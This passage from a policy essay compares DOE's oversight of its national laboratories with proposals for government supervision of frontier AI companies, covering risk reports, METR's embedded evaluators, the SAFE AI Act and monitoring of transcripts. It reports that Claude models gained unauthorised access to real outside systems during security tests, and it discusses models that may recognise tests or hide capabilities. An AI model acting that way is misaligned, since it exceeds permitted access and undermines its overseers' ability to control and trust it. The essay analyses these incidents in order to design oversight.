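No laboratory under the Office of Science designs nuclear weapons, and the NNSA has no laboratory devoted to open research. The weapons laboratories therefore combine secrecy, dangerous materials and the NNSA's different style of supervision. The example of Idaho suggests that dangerous materials are not decisive, but no laboratory provides a similar way to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the NNSA's supervision. Pacific Northwest, an Office of Science laboratory, does some classified work, but much less than Los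 Alamos.

The office also introduced many of its practices within a few years of one another, so nobody can say whether the ten-year plans helped more than the peer reviews or the single contact for data. Some of the practices may also result from good relations. A site office that already trusts its laboratory finds it easier to cut inspections, and the laboratory then has more reason to be open.

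The commission wanted DOE to extend the peer reviews to the weapons laboratories. Starting with only one would have tested whether the office's methods work on secret and dangerous research.

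## What would this experience mean for a government-sponsored AI laboratory?

Private companies develop frontier AI, the most capable models, and do much of the work in secret. The government neither owns their buildings nor sets their research goals. Several recent proposals would bring the companies and the government closer, and some borrow openly from DOE. The proposals compare AI with federal research centers, nuclear hazard categories, fighter-jet contracts and inspectors in weapons factories. The comparisons below with contractor assurance systems, site offices and award fees are inferences from DOE's record, not claims made in the proposals.

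### What the proposals borrow

The Federation of American Scientists proposes the closest copy of the DOE model in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The laboratory would be an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department and would supply technical expertise on matters such as export controls. For oversight, the federation relies on the sponsor's relationship with the laboratory, arguing that a long-term partnership "ensures alignment with government priorities" while the laboratory's independence keeps its analysis objective.

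The word "ensures" is too strong, because Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest are both FFRDCs with long histories, yet their relations with DOE have been very different. A laboratory that mainly advised the government could still be valuable, because it would help officials judge what AI companies told them.

Other proposals would use the laboratories DOE already has. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls DOE and its laboratories "natural starting points" for partnerships with AI companies on secure development. The government would share intelligence with the companies, test security rules in pilot programs, and share costs so that companies did not pay disproportionately for measures that mainly protect the country. But as DOE's cost-reimbursement contracts show, a company has less reason to economise when it is spending the government's money.

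*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a plan for the United States and its allies to build computing clusters with private firms. The plan is modeled on the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft built by one lead contractor and subcontractors in several countries. Governments with different aims could block one another or let the lead contractor exploit their disagreements. DOE already faces this risk with fewer supervisors.

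Security is the main argument for going further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that protecting very powerful AI may be beyond the private sector, partly because well-resourced states could steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also starts from the threat of espionage and sabotage, and treats the project's ownership, funding and chain of command as separate problems. DOE's history supports separating them, since the government has always owned Los Alamos but has had trouble settling who is in charge of its security.

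A bill in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make DOE an evaluator instead of a sponsor. The department would test advanced AI systems and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent form of federal oversight. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis by a group that fears superintelligent AI, notes that the options include licensing, a new agency and even nationalisation.

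### Is training a "what" or a "how"?

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* describes contractor operation as a partnership in which the government sets the missions and the private sector carries them out. This familiar division between "what" and "how" fits AI badly if officials apply it literally.

A sponsor might ask for a model that can find flaws in power station software. Few people would object to that goal. The danger lies in how the operator pursues it, including what behaviour it rewards in training, who can copy the weights and whether the model can access the internet during tests.

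Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had four incidents of this kind. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the open internet. A sponsor that kept to the "what" could have approved every test and had no say over the internet connection.

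However, DOE has always controlled some of its operators' methods, and it has its own rules for explosives, nuclear safety and classified information. An AI sponsor could likewise regulate a short list of hazardous steps, such as moving model weights or giving a model access to outside systems, and let the operator choose its research methods. The list would need regular revision, because a step that is harmless with one model may be dangerous with the next.

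*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more systematic version, in which DOE's laboratories, the federal standards agency NIST and several security and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale, which would be modeled partly on DOE's nuclear hazard categories and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

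The nuclear comparison has a practical weakness, because staff can weigh plutonium before they begin work but may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* includes a warning that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* similarly argues that the government cannot simply run the tests because adequate ones don't yet exist. A hazard scale would therefore have to put an untested model in a high category until someone showed that it belonged in a lower one.

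That default would give an uninformed sponsor some authority, because the operator would have to supply evidence before it got approval. But refusal gives the sponsor power only if it stops the work, and a company with its own money and computers could build the model outside the government contract.

### Company risk reports and contractor assurance

AI companies already produce something close to a DOE operator's self-assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it acted in ways its developers did not intend. The company lists weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Claude also reviewed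 the assessment.

A periodic risk report is only part of what DOE expects from a contractor assurance system. The report can explain why a company thinks its models are safe, but officials would also need a list of unresolved problems showing how long each had been open.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August section and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not redact anything.

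Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

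DOE often merged the question of whether a site was safe with the question of whether the operator had good grounds for saying so, at Y-12 and in the clean-up contracts that GAO audited in 2026. METR's review kept the two questions separate, which is better because an operator can be right by luck or for a reason that will soon stop being true.

The second possibility is a particular problem in AI. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that assurance no longer holds when a more capable model replaces it. Similarly, a building that holds only a gram of plutonium may be safe with a poor alarm, but this does not show that the alarm would be adequate for a kilogram.

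METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). It agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. An evaluator who had only the company's report would have had to accept a weak argument or reject a correct conclusion.

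### What more access changed

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

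The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supports the company's judgement that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models it had on 15 July. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. DOE's inspectors found something comparable in 2024, when operators ranked near misses lower than their own procedures required. The AI case is less certain because METR did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold.

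Greater access also exposed the evaluators to more confidential information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing.

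An FFRDC's duty of full disclosure would help here, because officials could see the redacted evidence even if the public could not. But DOE has often failed to use its right to information, and even if the government received every file, it would need people who could tell which ones mattered.

### Would resident evaluators work like a site office?

METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies by law. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November. One of them, Maloy, describes the aim as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

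*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft SAFE AI Act, which would rely on federal evaluators, with two rival bills that would rely on independent verification organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a specified level of human oversight. These powers would let officials regulate how companies do AI research more directly than they regulate how most science is done at DOE.

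The table compares three kinds of resident overseer.

| | DOE site office | METR team at Anthropic | SAFE AI Act evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | DOE | A nonprofit | Federal government |
| Source of access | The operator's contract | Agreement with the company | Law |
| Main work | Managing the contract and following daily operations | Assessing and reporting risk | Testing models before use or release |
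| Who can stop an activity | Contracting officer, or any DOE employee in an emergency | Anthropic | Commerce Secretary, for releases |

Supporters of resident evaluators usually cite other precedents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points to Pentagon staff who oversee work inside contractors' factories and the examiners of large banks and nuclear power plants. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, he also compared them to bank supervisors.

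The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. A government evaluator would have firmer authority but might develop the same ties, as Argonne's site office may have done when it defended the laboratory to DOE's enforcement staff.

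Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the broken equipment but did not intervene, which also suggests that stationing staff on site is not enough. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary clear power over releases, but evaluators would need equally clear rules for matters short of a release decision, such as a time limit on temporary fixes for a monitoring fault.

Staffing would be difficult. At the Office of Science's ratio of about 8.5 site office employees per 1,000 laboratory staff, an AI company with 5,000 staff would have 42 or 43 resident officials, and five such companies would have more than 200. These figures are illustrative, since many site office staff handle contracts and buildings, which a test team would not. But the Council on Foreign Relations considers people who can test frontier models the scarcest resource, and finds that such expertise has increasingly moved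 into the private sector. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a framework proposed by OpenAI, thought that most components of such a system, including thresholds and assessors, did not yet exist.

Officials may not have long to prepare. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

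### Why an AI company would be harder to control

DOE keeps the laboratory when it dismisses an operator. But an AI company may own the models and computers and employ the staff, so a government that ended the relationship could lose access to everything it had been paying for. The government would then have more reason than the company to fear a change of operator.

The government could reduce this problem by buying the computers, keeping a copy of the weights and writing the contract so that staff could transfer to a new operator. Staff might not want to transfer, though, if the old company offered them shares and more interesting work. And a copy of the weights loses value quickly if the people who can improve on them have left.

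Money gives the sponsor little influence either. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue from AI services, the $63.4 million fee once available at Los Alamos would equal about eleven hours of revenue. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million in 2025, about a day and a half of that company's revenue. A low grade from a government customer might damage the company's reputation, but the loss of the fee alone would hardly matter.

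*Soft Nationalization* argues that the AI industry's size makes a new Manhattan Project unlikely. Unlike early nuclear research, AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and the paper predicts that the government will increase its control gradually. If that is right, officials would have to supervise companies whose main customers and investors were outside the government. DOE has some experience of this at Sandia, where outside customers provided about a third of the budget, but those customers did not own Sandia.

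AI also develops too quickly for DOE's methods of supervision. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 14 weeks later and its review of automated research 16 weeks later. That is quick by DOE's standards but slow if a company can introduce a more capable model in the meantime. A yearly evaluation would mostly describe models that the company no longer considered its best. Reviews would have to start when a model reached some level of capability, or before the company gave it greater access, rather than on a date in the fiscal calendar.

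The company would also have more say over the rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal law Anthropic had circulated in Congress could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Like the DOE laboratory directors who proposed a higher limit for delegated construction projects, the company knows the work well but stands to gain from looser supervision, so its advice needs an independent check.

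### Where the government would be stronger

An AI sponsor could have much better records than DOE's. Anthropic searched about 141,000 model transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests, and found three incidents. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found four incidents in all and no others as serious. Nobody at Rocky Flats could have searched years of plant operations in this way.

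Anthropic's first scan of its records, however, missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January 2026. The company noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, seven months after the incident, so the outside request helped to uncover the failure.

Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. Officials would have to use AI to read the logs, and if they used the operator's model, they would also depend on it to assess its own behaviour or that of similar models. They could limit this risk by using another company's model and checking a random sample by hand. They would also need to confirm that the logs were complete.

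The government also has powers that do not depend on a contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", and proposed minimum federal standards instead (ARI, 2026). These interventions cost a company far more than a reduced fee would. But a company cannot learn much from a penalty if it does not know the reasons for it, a complaint some of the NNSA's operators made about their yearly evaluations. Controlling releases also does not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

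A sponsor might be able to exercise control at an earlier stage through computing. Training a frontier model takes many chips in a few large data centers, and these are easier to find and count than researchers working on laptops. If the government owned the computers that its AI laboratory used, officials could refuse a project more computing time, much as DOE can withhold money. This would work only as long as the operator could not run the project elsewhere.

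DOE can also offer AI companies resources they lack. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains that laboratory supercomputers such as Venado and El Capitan can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects on a scale unmatched elsewhere, and the results can help train new models. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* acknowledges that the government has access to classified intelligence that no company can replicate. The sponsor may therefore know more than the operator about who is trying to break into a data center. Officials could give useful orders about data center security even if they know much less than the company about how to train a model.

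### Would close direction drive people away?

Opponents doubt that the government should seek this control at all. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central management or public ownership, and that AI is the latest case. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

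Reviewers found both excessive control and healthy science at DOE's weapons laboratories, so the record gives both sides some support. But scientists who wanted to design nuclear warheads had few other places to work. An AI researcher who got tired of waiting for permission could join a competitor within weeks, so pointless approvals would probably do damage much sooner at an AI laboratory.

DOE seldom had to consider whether delay might be desirable, because a late telescope or accelerator is simply a loss. But some people want AI to develop more slowly. OpenAI argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit that pace. *Soft Nationalization*, however, predicts that the United States will not choose to slow frontier AI without an international agreement that includes rivals such as China. A sponsor competing with those rivals may approve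 risky work quickly and still make researchers wait months for permission to hire someone.

Holding back a model while evaluators test it can be worth the delay, because the tests can reveal something that changes the decision. Making a team seek approval to move money between two experiments also causes delay, but it usually reveals nothing about danger.
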